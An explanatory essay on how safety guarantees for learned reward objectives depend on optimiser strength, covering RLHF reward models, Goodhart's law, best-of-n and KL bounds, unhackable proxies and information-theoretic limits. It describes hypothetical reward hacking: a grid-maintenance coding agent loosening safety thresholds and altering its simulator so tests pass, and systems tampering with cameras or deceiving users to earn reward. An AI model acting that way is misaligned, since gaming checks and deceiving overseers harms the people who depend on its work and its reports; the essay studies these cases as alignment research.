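# How strong an optimiser should safety guarantees for a learned objective assume?

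## What a safety guarantee for a learned objective says, and where the optimiser enters

A learned objective is a score that developers fit to data and then use as the target for an AI system's behaviour, because nobody can write down directly what people want from the system. The most common kind is a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Researchers call this number the proxy reward because it stands in for the true reward, a score that would express exactly what the designers want but that nobody observes.

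A safety guarantee for a learned objective is a claim that optimising the proxy reward will not lose too much true reward. Some guarantees are theorems and others are generalisations from experiments. All of them depend on how wrong the proxy can be and, though this is sometimes left unstated, on the optimiser. The optimiser is whatever process changes or selects behaviour to raise the proxy reward, whether by training, by drawing many samples and keeping the best, or by planning. A reward model that sorts ordinary answers well can still rank a dreadful answer first among a billion candidates, so it may be safe to use with a weak optimiser but dangerous with a strong one.

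### From comparisons to a reward model

For language models, learned objectives come mainly from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual pipeline. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on examples of good answers. They then show people pairs of answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and fit a reward model to the choices. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores more highly.

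One of the survey's examples comes from PRISM, a dataset of conversations with 1,500 people in 75 countries. When asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and the user should check recent sources. The person preferred the second answer. The label records only that preference, so a reward model fitted to many such labels may learn to reward the correct name, the polite caveat, or both.

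The fitting step rests on the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference in reward into a probability of winning:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being chosen. An answer whose reward is one unit higher has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is three units higher has a 95% chance. Developers choose the network's parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Only differences in reward enter the formula, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities, and the scale has no natural zero.

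The optimisation step changes a policy, which gives the probability of each output or action in each situation. A language model's policy gives the probability of each response to each prompt. The reference policy is the policy before optimisation, which in RLHF is usually the fine-tuned model from the first stage. Developers commonly reduce the proxy reward by a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from the reference policy.

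Such scores can also come from AI judges and automatic checkers such as unit tests. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) count these as the same kind of proxy as scores based on human choices, because each reduces a many-sided aim to one number.

### Why optimisation leaves the data behind

In the second stage, people compare answers from the reference policy. Optimisation then changes which answers the policy gives. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses "reward-model generalization gap" for the resulting difference between how well the reward model predicts preferences on its training data and on the optimised policy's outputs.

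Selection makes this worse than an ordinary change of data would. A reward model overrates some answers and underrates others, and over the training data the errors may roughly cancel. But an optimiser favours high scores, which an answer can earn by being good or by being overrated. As Liu and colleagues point out, a small average error can therefore become a large loss once a policy concentrates on answers where the error is large.

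Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, built a toy example small enough to plot. The "answers" are points in a square, the true reward is a bumpy surface above it, and the starting policy scatters points around the centre. They fitted a reward model with one hidden layer of four units to comparisons between those points. Near the centre, it ranked pairs well. As training moved the policy outwards, the model's accuracy on the policy's own points fell quickly, and the policy's true reward rose at first and then fell. They then refitted the model to the same comparisons, giving more weight to points the current policy favours. After three rounds of this, the policy was close to the best one.

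More comparisons of the same kind would not have fixed the problem. Ackermann and colleagues show that even unlimited data from the starting policy leads only to the best approximation of the true reward on that policy's outputs, which in general is not the best one for later policies. They assume that no setting of the network's parameters reproduces the true reward exactly, which is a weak assumption for human preferences.

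Their language-model results are less clear. In one summarisation test, judged by a larger reward model instead of humans, the full method raised the win rate from 59.6% to 71.7%. But a variant that kept the old reward model and only updated the penalty's reference policy during training reached 67.5%. So about two thirds of the gain, in a single training run, came from something other than repairing the reward model.

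*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) evaluates a fitted reward by the true reward of the policy obtained by optimising it, rather than by the fitted reward's prediction error on reference data. A fitted reward can be highly accurate on held-out comparisons and still lead to a bad policy.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The general name for this pattern is Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms:

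- Regressional: the proxy is the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for noise.
- Extremal: selection reaches a region where the usual relation between proxy and goal no longer holds.
- Causal: someone intervenes to raise the proxy in a way that does not raise the goal.
- Adversarial: an agent with different goals exploits the fact that someone is selecting on the proxy.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of agents that are part of the world they act in, illustrates regressional Goodhart with the example of picking basketball players by height alone. Height helps, but the tallest candidate is unlikely to be the best player. The essay treats this variant as the easiest to beat, because a selector can use Bayes' rule to work out how far to discount a high score. Manheim and Garrabrant call it unavoidable. Both are right, because the discount corrects the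 estimate but doesn't remove the noise, so the selector still ends up with a less good player than a perfect measure would have found. Extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate, since behaviour can change sharply as optimisation grows, with little warning in the ordinary cases.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses answer length as an example of causal Goodhart in reward models. In the example, longer answers are often better because informative answers tend to be long. A reward model may learn length as a feature, and optimisation then produces long answers that are no more informative. The paper's experiments don't cover adversarial Goodhart because the models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, so it advises caution in extrapolating the results.

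Manheim and Garrabrant also point out that how much these effects matter depends on how much power goes into optimising the proxy.

### The general form of a guarantee

Write J(π) for the expected true reward of a policy π, and π* for the best available policy. The regret of π is the true reward lost by using it instead:

regret(π) = J(π*) − J(π)

A guarantee for a learned objective then has the following shape.

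> Every policy π that the assumed optimiser could produce from the proxy has regret at most B under every true reward within a stated error ε of the proxy.

This guarantee has two adjustable parts, the error allowed and the optimiser allowed. Widening either makes the guarantee cover more situations, but it also means taking the worst case over a larger set, so the bound B can only stay the same or rise. Once B reaches the full range of the reward, the guarantee is empty because even the worst possible policy satisfies it. Choosing how strong an optimiser to assume means choosing which policies to include in the second clause.

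The error clause also needs care, because an obvious measure of error can be useless. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with any reward function that distinguishes between policies, multiplied once by a tiny positive number and once by the matching negative number. The two results are almost identical as lists of numbers, but they rank all policies in opposite orders, so an optimiser for one would find the worst policy for the other. STARC distances avoid this by first standardising both rewards, which removes differences that don't affect the ranking of policies, and then measuring how far apart they are.

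The STARC guarantee also makes an assumption about the optimiser, though it does not use the word. If one policy scores at least as well as another on the proxy, then switching to it loses an amount of true reward that is at most a constant times the STARC distance, scaled by the range of the true reward. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) calls any distance with this property "sound". The condition covers every policy that raises the proxy score, by any amount and by any route. An earlier distance, EPIC, came with a regret bound for optimal policies only, which does not cover a policy that training has only partly optimised. So the sets of policies that different guarantees cover do not always fall on a single scale from weak to strong optimisers.

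The theory of reward learning does not yet have a general account of how the loss depends on optimisation pressure when the error in the proxy is fixed. There are answers for particular optimisers and kinds of error. Stating the question precisely requires a way to measure pressure.

### Measuring optimisation

Three common measures of an optimiser's strength are the density ratio, the KL divergence, and the n in best-of-n. Each is relative to the reference policy.

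The density ratio is how many times more likely an output is under the new policy than under the reference policy. If the reference policy gives some answer once in a million attempts and the new policy gives it once in a thousand, the ratio for that answer is 1,000. Capping the ratio for every output is a strict condition, since a single output can violate it.

The KL divergence (for Kullback–Leibler) is the expected logarithm of the density ratio, with the expectation taken over the new policy's own outputs:

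KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E_π [ log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ]

Because KL divergence is an average, it can stay small even when one density ratio is very large. For example, a policy might match the reference policy 99% of the time and otherwise give one particular answer, which the reference policy gives once in a billion attempts. The density ratio for that answer is about ten million, but the KL divergence is only about 0.15 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms).

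Best-of-n draws n outputs from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Here n measures the optimisation and has the advantage of being a simple count of samples. The density ratio never exceeds n, because best-of-n can return a given answer only if at least one of the n draws produces it, and the chance of this is at most n times the answer's probability under the reference policy.

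The KL divergence of best-of-n takes slightly more work. Rank all possible outputs by proxy reward and give each a percentile u between 0 and 1. A single draw lands on every percentile with equal density, while the best of n draws has density n·u^(n−1), piled up near the top. Averaging the logarithm of that density over the draws that best-of-n keeps gives log n + (n−1)·E[log u]. The mean of log u is −1/n, so the result is:

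KL ≤ log n − (n−1)/n

| n | Bound on KL (nats) | Largest possible density ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 10 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 1,000 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 60,000 |

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula is an upper bound, although many papers have quoted it as an equality. The gap can be large. For a model with two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.7 nats, while the formula keeps growing with n. The formula can also be badly off for one-word answers, because the derivation above assumes that the same output rarely appears twice among the n draws. That assumption is usually fair for long texts. If no single response has a probability above one in a billion, the paper's bound puts the formula's error at n = 1,000 below 0.002 nats.

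The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling grows with the logarithm of n, so going from 1,000 samples to 60,000 adds only about four nats. The direction of the divergence also matters. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives a bound of n − 1 − log n for the divergence of the reference policy from the best-of-n policy, or about 992 nats at n = 1,000. A KL value also does not determine the maximum density ratio. Best-of-1,000 has a divergence of at most 5.9 nats, but a policy with a divergence of 5.9 nats can have a density ratio far above 1,000.

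### One guarantee worked through

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a guarantee in which both adjustable parts are easy to see. The error ε is the root-mean-square difference between the proxy and the true reward, over responses from the reference policy. The optimiser is best-of-n. They measure regret against some good comparison policy, and they need a coverage number C, the average density ratio of that policy, which is large when the reference policy seldom produces the answers that the comparison policy favours. For rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound is:

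regret ≲ C/n + √n · ε

The term C/n accounts for drawing too few samples, since the good answers may not be among them when n is small. The term √n · ε accounts for the error from relying on the proxy. Best-of-n makes no response more than n times as likely, which caps the density ratio at n, so it can raise the mean squared error by a factor of at most n and the root-mean-square error by at most √n.

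Some made-up numbers show how much the guarantee depends on n. Let C be 10 and ε be 0.01, meaning the reward model is off by one point in a hundred on typical answers. At n = 100 the two terms are 0.1 each, and their total of 0.2 is a useful guarantee. At n = 10,000 the first term is almost zero, but the second is 1, the whole range of the reward, so the guarantee is empty. This is due to the change in the optimiser, since the reward model and its error are the same in both cases.

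Huang and colleagues construct problems in which the regret of best-of-n grows like √n · ε, up to logarithmic factors, so a tighter proof could not remove the growth with n in the worst case. Typical reward models may or may not behave like these constructions.

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives a similar bound for an optimiser with a KL penalty of weight 1/β. Under a condition on the class of reward functions, the regret is at most β/2 times a coverage factor times the variance of the reward error on the data. Weakening the penalty raises β, and the bound rises in proportion. However, regret is defined differently here, because the objective includes the KL penalty. Zero regret therefore means doing as well as the best policy under the penalised objective, and that policy may earn less true reward than one that maximises true reward alone.

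### Four assumptions about the optimiser

The guarantees in the literature fill in the optimiser clause in four main ways.

A perfect optimiser, or maximiser, finds the policy with the highest proxy reward, however far it is from the reference policy. A guarantee that assumes a perfect optimiser must hold with no limit on search, and some such guarantees also cover every policy that increases the proxy reward.

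A bounded optimiser favours high proxy reward only up to a stated limit, such as a maximum density ratio or a maximum n. The quantiliser, an agent that picks at random from the top fraction of its options, is designed to respect such a limit.

A KL-regularised optimiser maximises the proxy reward minus a multiple of the KL divergence from the reference policy. Guarantees for such an optimiser hold for a given penalty weight or a given KL budget, measured in nats.

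The optimisers in use are developers' current training runs and sampling procedures, with the computing power used for them. For these optimisers, the bound comes from experiments that measure a stand-in for the true reward as optimisation proceeds. In these experiments, the stand-in first rises and then often falls.

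## The case for assuming a perfect optimiser

The strongest assumption is that the optimiser has no limits, so it will find whatever scores highest on the learned objective. Developers who could show that an objective is safe on this assumption would not need to estimate how capable their systems are or will become. People who favour the assumption argue mainly that such estimates are too unreliable for a safety guarantee to depend on. But most of the theorems about unlimited optimisers are negative, showing that an objective usually fails if it omits or misjudges anything important.

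### The omnipotence test and scalable control

In *Omnipotence test for AI safety* (last edited in 2016), Eliezer Yudkowsky asks what a system would do if it suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome it chose. If it would do harm, he counts that as a bug in the design, even if nobody expects the system to become that powerful. He compares this to NASA engineers finding that a certain alignment of four planets would crash their rocket's code and blow up the engines. They would still treat this as a problem even if no such alignment was due for a century, because the crash would show that the program handles some general case wrongly.

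Yudkowsky doesn't want safety to rest on guesses about what a system can't know or do. A team that relies on a pause button, for example, is guessing that capabilities will never grow faster than a programmer can react. He would prefer a system that detects its own new capabilities and waits for approval before using them. Precautions that assume limited powers, such as a Faraday cage around the hardware, are his second line of defence.

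A system would pass the test if it suspended itself to disk, since the test does not require it to use unlimited power well. So a system with a badly flawed reward model could still pass if something other than the reward decides when it acts. The theorems below, however, concern systems that only raise a score.

In *Scalable AI control*, an essay on Arbital, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano makes the milder demand that methods keep working as AI improves, without needing new insights each time, but only for simple, foreseeable improvements such as faster computers and better optimisation. In reinforcement learning, however, the limit of better optimisation is a system that chooses the output with the highest reward. If a user rewards a system by pressing a button, a weak learner may serve the user well, but a strong one may deceive or threaten the user into pressing it.

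Christiano presents this limit as a research method, not a forecast. The limit assumes that nobody will get better at designing rewards, an assumption he calls implausible. He guesses in the essay that doing nothing special about control would turn out fine. He compares himself to a car engineer who looks for new safety features even though next year's model will probably include all the sensible precautions.

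Christiano (2021), in *My research methodology*, describes a routine that follows from this. He proposes a training algorithm, then looks for a plausible story in which it produces an AI that deceives its developers and resists correction. If he finds one, he rejects the algorithm. For example, suppose a system predicts the video footage that its plans would lead to, people rate the footage, and the system searches for plans with high ratings. In Christiano's story, the search finds a plan that tampers with the cameras so that people see pleasant but false footage. He doesn't know whether or when this would happen, but the story is consistent with everything he knows about the world, so he looks for a better algorithm. He put the chance of finding one without a plausible failure story at 25–50%.

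This is less demanding than the omnipotence test because the story has to be "plausible". Christiano threw out one story because it required a computer to simulate, in full physical detail, a world that contained the computer, though he kept a less extreme version. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, uses the same method and admits that the method "may completely miss strategies that exploit important structure in realistic ML models".

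### Different reasons for assuming the worst

People make worst-case assumptions for several reasons, and an objection to one of them may not touch the others.

One reason to assume a perfect optimiser is that a search favouring high scores may select a harmful high-scoring output even if such outputs are rare. One in a billion is enough if the search can find it. A critic of this assumption has to show that no such output exists or that the search can't reach it.

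A different argument is that most of the systems training could produce are harmful. This argument depends on how common harmful systems are. If training doesn't tend to favour harmful networks, and half of the networks it might produce are harmless, about half of training runs will turn out well. Treating training as an adversary would then exaggerate the danger.

A third reason to assume a perfect optimiser is that the resulting guarantees are more general. Cryptographers design ciphers as if someone were reading every message. Usually nobody is, but a cipher that is secure under that assumption is also secure in easier conditions. Showing that the assumption makes the problem unsolvable would be a better objection than showing that it is unrealistic. Researchers may also study bad scenarios because their work would make the most difference there, without implying anything about how likely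 those scenarios are.

Selection is the most direct of these reasons for learned objectives, but its strength depends on how thorough the search is. In the comments on his 2021 essay, Christiano accepted that severe misalignment is in some sense the default result of optimising for almost anything, but denied that this makes it the default result of trying to build useful AI. The generality argument doesn't depend on a forecast, but it is vulnerable to impossibility theorems.

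### Unhackable proxies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave a formal condition for a proxy to be safe under any optimisation at all. Write Ĵ(π) for the expected proxy reward of a policy and J(π) for its expected true reward. A proxy is hackable over a set of policies if the set contains two policies π and π′ with:

Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π) and J(π′) < J(π)

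A proxy is unhackable if no increase in proxy reward can lower the true reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, 2025) illustrates a hackable proxy with a chess program that is rewarded for capturing pieces. The program might choose a line that wins a lot of material but probably loses the game, so training on this reward could make a good player worse.

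The 2022 paper gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose each clean room is worth 1 to the owner, but the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot either cleans each room or doesn't, it has eight policies. No switch from one policy to another raises the proxy while lowering the true reward. But if the proxy counts only the attic, switching from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning just the attic raises the proxy from 0 to 1 and lowers the true reward from 2 to 1.

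The proxy that counts two rooms was unhackable over eight policies, but it becomes hackable when the robot can randomise. Suppose the robot always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic on half of all days. Its proxy reward averages 0.5 and its true reward averages 1.5. If it switches to cleaning only the attic, every day, the proxy reward rises to 1 and the true reward falls to 1.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. This is because expected reward is a sum of the rewards for each action in each state, weighted by how often the policy takes that action there. Each expected reward therefore increases in a fixed direction across the space of possible weights. If the two directions differ, then from any interior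 point some step raises one expected reward and lowers the other.

The same result holds for any set of policies with some volume in this space, including the set of policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy and the set of nearly deterministic policies.

If the set of policies is finite, however, and at least two of them behave differently, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is not constant and does not rank the policies exactly as the true reward does. The proof gradually changes the true reward into one that reverses the order of some pair of policies. Before any pair reverses, some pair must tie, and the reward at that point can serve as the proxy because it loses a distinction but ranks no pair in the wrong order.

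Whether a proxy is unhackable therefore depends on which policies the optimiser can reach. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that a proxy is unhackable over a set of just two policies, the reference policy and the proxy's optimum. This rules out a loss in going from the reference policy to the optimum, but it doesn't cover the policies that training passes through on the way.

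The theorem about finite sets also provides limited reassurance. It shows that some unhackable proxy exists, but a reward model fitted to data needn't be unhackable. A neural network can represent only finitely many policies, because computers store its parameters with limited precision, but these policies are so numerous and closely spaced that almost any disagreement between the proxy and the true reward will show up somewhere among them.

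Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict". It counts a proxy as hackable even if the only policies the proxy undervalues are ones no training run would discover. Their example is a robot that fails to discover a solution to climate change while learning to wash dishes. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, call the condition "clearly too restrictive" for a definition of reward hacking, because it rules out reasonable but imperfect proxies. Skalse and colleagues also stress that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking in practice.

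Their definition also covers imperfect optimisers. Suppose cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen is worth 1, 1.5 and 3 to the owner, and the proxy gives 1 for each room. A perfect maximiser cleans all three rooms, which is also best for the owner. But a weaker optimiser that starts by cleaning only the kitchen might switch to cleaning the attic and bedroom, which raises the proxy reward from 1 to 2 but lowers the true reward from 3 to 2.5. So a guarantee for a perfect maximiser doesn't necessarily hold for weaker optimisers, and developers who treat the perfect maximiser as the worst case also need to check the intermediate policies.

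### What a small reward distance guarantees

Unhackability allows no disagreement between two reward functions, while STARC distances, introduced in the previous section, measure how much they disagree. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* uses a version in which a distance near 0 means that two rewards rank policies in almost the same order, and a distance near 1 means almost the opposite order. Almost all pairs of reward functions have a distance near 0.5, which means that they are roughly unrelated.

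If d is the STARC distance between the proxy and the true reward, the guarantee for switching from π₁ to a policy π₂ that scores no lower on the proxy is:

J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≤ U · (max J − min J) · d

Here U is a constant that doesn't depend on the two rewards. Since π₂ can be the proxy's optimum, the bound holds even for a perfect optimiser.

In the STARC paper, Skalse and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For any two rewards, some switch doesn't lower the proxy reward but loses at least L · (max J − min J) · d of true reward, where L is another positive constant. If, for illustration, U were 2 and L were 0.5, the worst possible loss at a distance of 0.05 would be between 2.5% and 10% of the range of the true reward.

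The bound is tight in the sense that a small distance is both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss, and any other distance with both properties agrees with a STARC distance up to constant factors. The bound can still be numerically loose if U is much larger than L. The switch that causes the loss may also be one that no practical optimiser would make. A better way of comparing rewards wouldn't change this, but considering a smaller set of policies might.

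In tests on small random environments, with 49,152 pairs of rewards, a STARC distance had a correlation of 0.86 with regret, compared with 0.78 for the earlier EPIC distance. Turning a measured distance into a guarantee is harder. In Reacher, a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between a reward and an altered version that ranks all policies identically was about 0.9, when it should have been 0. The estimate for the exact opposite reward was about 1.7. The estimates did put the tested rewards in the expected order, which would help a developer choose between reward functions, but a bound on the loss also needs the size of the distance to be right.

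### What happens to features that the proxy omits

STARC distances measure how far apart two rewards are, but not why they differ. One common cause is that people leave things they care about out of the reward, often because those things are hard to measure. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study this case in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). In their model, the state of the world has several attributes that people value, and improving any of them uses up limited resources. The proxy counts only some of these attributes. The robot keeps raising the proxy score until it is as close as possible to the highest feasible value.

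If this process converges, every attribute the proxy omits ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly, spend the freed resources on an attribute the proxy counts, and get a higher score.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a system that recommends content. The designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Their utility is the sum of these four quantities, whose squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality.

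Some invented starting values show what happens. Suppose no attribute can go below zero.

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 3 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 4 | 17.4 |
| Balanced | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Proxy optimum | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimisation helps at first because the starting point has too little revenue and engagement. Past the balanced point, each further gain on the proxy adds less value than is lost through reduced diversity and well-being.

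The loss in this example is limited, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give conditions under which it can become arbitrarily large. For any level of utility u, if no attribute can grow or shrink without limit among the feasible states with utility of at least u, then there is a highest proxy score among those states. If the robot can push an omitted attribute low enough, it can free up enough resources to beat that score, and any state that beats it must have utility below u. The argument works only if every cut frees up resources, however deep it is. In the table, cuts stop freeing up resources at zero, because the square of a negative number is positive, so the example illustrates the decline but not the unlimited loss.

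Their result depends on the robot pursuing one proxy forever. If people can change the proxy at regular intervals, based on how the robot has allocated resources so far, in theory they gain utility even under adversarial assumptions. A proxy that refers to the whole state of the world can also help. This is their theoretical case for penalising a system's impact on things the designers didn't mention.

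### How much information a safe objective needs

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) asks how much a designer would have to tell a perfect optimiser to make it safe. A consequentialist objective scores outcomes and ignores how the system brought them about. In the paper's model, the true reward gives each outcome a number between −1 and 1. The designer supplies a proxy for this reward before the agent learns how the world works. The agent then learns the probability of each outcome under each policy and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

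#### Their definition of catastrophe

The paper defines catastrophe using two baselines. The "contemporary value" is the best expected true reward from a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the true reward. The paper's example is a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network, which will probably fall over and lie there, useless but harmless.

The "primordial value" is the best expected true reward from perfectly optimising a reward function that contains no information about what people want. A superintelligent robot maximising a random function of its camera images would do everything it could to make the cameras show high-scoring images, and the resulting world might look nothing like ours. So pursuing a random goal with great skill can be far worse than behaving randomly.

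A catastrophe is performance below a safety threshold, which can be anywhere from half a standard deviation above the primordial value up to the contemporary value. At the highest threshold, any result worse than the best uninformed policy counts as a catastrophe, so the term covers a wide range of losses. Marklund and colleagues have in mind cases where the primordial value is close to zero and the contemporary value is well above it.

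Their practical example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so the tests still pass. Outages become less frequent, but the risk of a huge blackout rises. The designers could forbid this trick once they knew about it, but the authors argue there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

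#### The lower bound

The main theorem gives a minimum for the information that a safe proxy must contain about the true reward:

information ≥ KL(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2) / p

V† is the safety threshold, V̄ is the primordial value and σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward when an agent optimises the best uninformed reward function. The KL factor is the divergence between two biased coins, one that lands heads with probability V† and one that lands heads with probability V̄ + σ̄/2. The attainability of an outcome is the chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, and p is the highest attainability of any outcome. A perfect optimiser will fall below the threshold if it pursues a proxy that contains less than this amount of information. This amount is also a lower limit on the size, in bits, of the dataset or other message from which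 the agent gets the proxy.

The paper's toy case explains both factors. Suppose each outcome has a 1% chance of being safe and a 1 in 1,000 chance of being attainable, all independently. Policies chosen at random are safe more than 1% of the time, so there is a gap between the two baselines. Now suppose the outcomes are sorted at random into 1,000 groups and the environment makes only one group attainable. The designer doesn't know which one. The agent will choose the attainable outcome with the highest proxy reward, so a safe outcome needs to have the highest proxy reward in many of the groups.

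For half of these top outcomes to be safe, instead of the 1% expected by chance, the proxy needs about 2.3 bits of information per group. Knowing which outcomes are safe in one group doesn't help with the others, so the total is about 2,300 bits. Marklund and colleagues compare this to a contingency plan, which has to list enough safe outcomes that at least one will be attainable.

#### Generalising across outcomes

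The first theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns one outcome is good learns nothing about another that is almost identical. A second version of the theorem divides the outcomes into known cells, with the true reward the same throughout each cell and independent between cells. The bound has the same form, except that p is now the highest attainability of any cell. An agent attains a cell by bringing about any outcome in it, so p is at least as large as before and the bound is usually weaker.

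Marklund and colleagues argue that generalisation is unlikely to solve the designer's problem. If each policy leads to one definite outcome, and the outcomes within a cell are either all attainable or all unattainable in any given environment, then a cell is no easier to attain than a single outcome. The bound is therefore as large as without generalisation.

#### Goldilocks' Law

Their third theorem limits the optimiser. The agent now maximises λ times its expected proxy reward, minus the KL divergence of its choice of policy from a baseline. The baseline is an even mixture of the best uninformed policies, and λ is the optimisation pressure. Under this limit, for any positive amount of information, there is a proxy containing no more than that amount and a pressure λ at which the agent does better than the contemporary value. The only condition is that the best uninformed policies sometimes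 differ in how well they would really do. They call this result Goldilocks' Law.

Very light pressure shows why this is possible. At λ = 0, the agent follows the baseline mixture. A small increase in λ moves some probability towards policies with a higher proxy reward. If proxy and true reward are positively correlated across the policies in the mixture, the true reward rises on average. This can happen even if the proxy is wrong about extreme outcomes, because the agent still seldom chooses the policies that lead to them.

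The theorem doesn't guarantee that every proxy has a useful setting of λ, and it doesn't give the size of the gain or a way for a developer to find the right pressure. Even a tiny improvement on a robot that falls over would satisfy it. But together with the lower bound, it shows that an objective can be useful under light optimisation even when perfect optimisation would be disastrous.

### How strong are the premises?

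Marklund and colleagues conclude that a safe objective would need a prohibitive amount of information. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that a contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. The formula doesn't easily give numbers that large, because the KL factor grows only with the logarithm of 1/(V̄ + σ̄/2). That factor is about 4 bits when the threshold is 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.001. If the most attainable outcome has a one in a billion chance of being attainable, the bound is then about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. Each two-way comparison supplies at most one bit, so supplying that much would take at least 4 billion comparisons. But half a gigabyte is much less than the text used to pretrain a language model.

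For the KL factor alone to reach a terabyte at the same threshold, V̄ + σ̄/2 would have to be about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion. The theorem counts the information needed to find some safe outcome. Unless safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare, this is much less than the information needed to describe one outcome in full, which may well be terabytes. Safe outcomes might be that rare among all possible strings of observations, most of which look like noise, but the paper doesn't estimate how rare they are.

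The claim depends heavily on attainability, and therefore on how well judgements generalise. One example of a broad cell is "the grid keeps running and its safety thresholds stay in place". Perhaps no single method would achieve this in every environment, but a capable operator could nearly always find one that works. The cell's attainability would then be close to 1, and the bound would fall to about 4 bits, though a lower bound of 4 bits doesn't show that 4 bits would be enough. Marklund and colleagues avoid this drop in the bound by assuming that outcomes in the same cell are equally attainable, which is doubtful for cells this broad. They leave a fuller treatment of generalisation to later work.

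The argument also assumes that the proxy contains no information about the environment beyond what follows from the true reward. But real designers know a good deal about what is attainable, and they collect preferences about outcomes from the actual world. The assumption could be defended by taking "environment" to mean only what the agent knows and the designers don't, but then the attainabilities should reflect the designers' knowledge too, which would raise some of them and could weaken the bound.

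The lower bound also assumes that the agent maximises exactly. Goldilocks' Law shows that some limited optimisers do well, but there is no theorem about how much optimisation pressure it takes to get from one situation to the other. Developers usually stop training early, which is a way of bounding the optimiser, and then deploy the system with frozen parameters. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that such a system is not explicitly optimising an objective once deployed, but note that some researchers worry it may behave as if it were. They call for work on when frozen systems are safe.

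Finally, the designer must fix the objective in advance. The authors agree that this is a poor way to use a capable system. People could correct the system as they watch it act, and it could ask about outcomes it is unsure of and learn from its surroundings what people want. This would reduce the information needed at the start. Their theorem doesn't cover such systems, and they leave open whether continual updating can prevent catastrophe. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result on updating is encouraging, but in their model people can revise the proxy before the damage is too great. The omnipotence test rules out relying on that, because a system that could bring about any outcome at once would leave no time to revise the proxy.

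### Does impossibility support the worst-case assumption?

These theorems describe what would happen if a perfect optimiser pursued an imperfect objective. They are not evidence that real systems are, or will become, perfect optimisers. The reasons to assume one are still those Yudkowsky and Christiano give, namely that optimisers seek out errors and that forecasts of capability are unreliable.

The theorems do make guarantees against a perfect optimiser hard to obtain. If developers had to show that a reward model is unhackable over all stochastic policies, practically every useful reward model would fail, so the test couldn't be used to separate good ones from bad ones. STARC bounds are better in this respect because they allow small losses, but to use them developers would need to know the reward model's distance from a true reward that they can't observe. Worst-case analysis is useful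 in cryptography because some ciphers withstand it, but no fixed learned objective is known to meet a comparable standard outside simple environments.

The results make a stronger case against relying on a learned objective alone, and the researchers use them in roughly that way. Skalse and colleagues recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a safe, controlled setting, then validating the policy before deployment. They also mention imitation learning, constrained reinforcement learning and quantilisers as alternatives to maximising a reward. Marklund and colleagues look to limits on capabilities and to objectives that keep changing. Yudkowsky proposes remedies other than a better reward function, such as pausing when new capabilities appear and acting only on approved kinds of plan. Other researchers argue that a trained system doesn't need an objective that would be safe to maximise.

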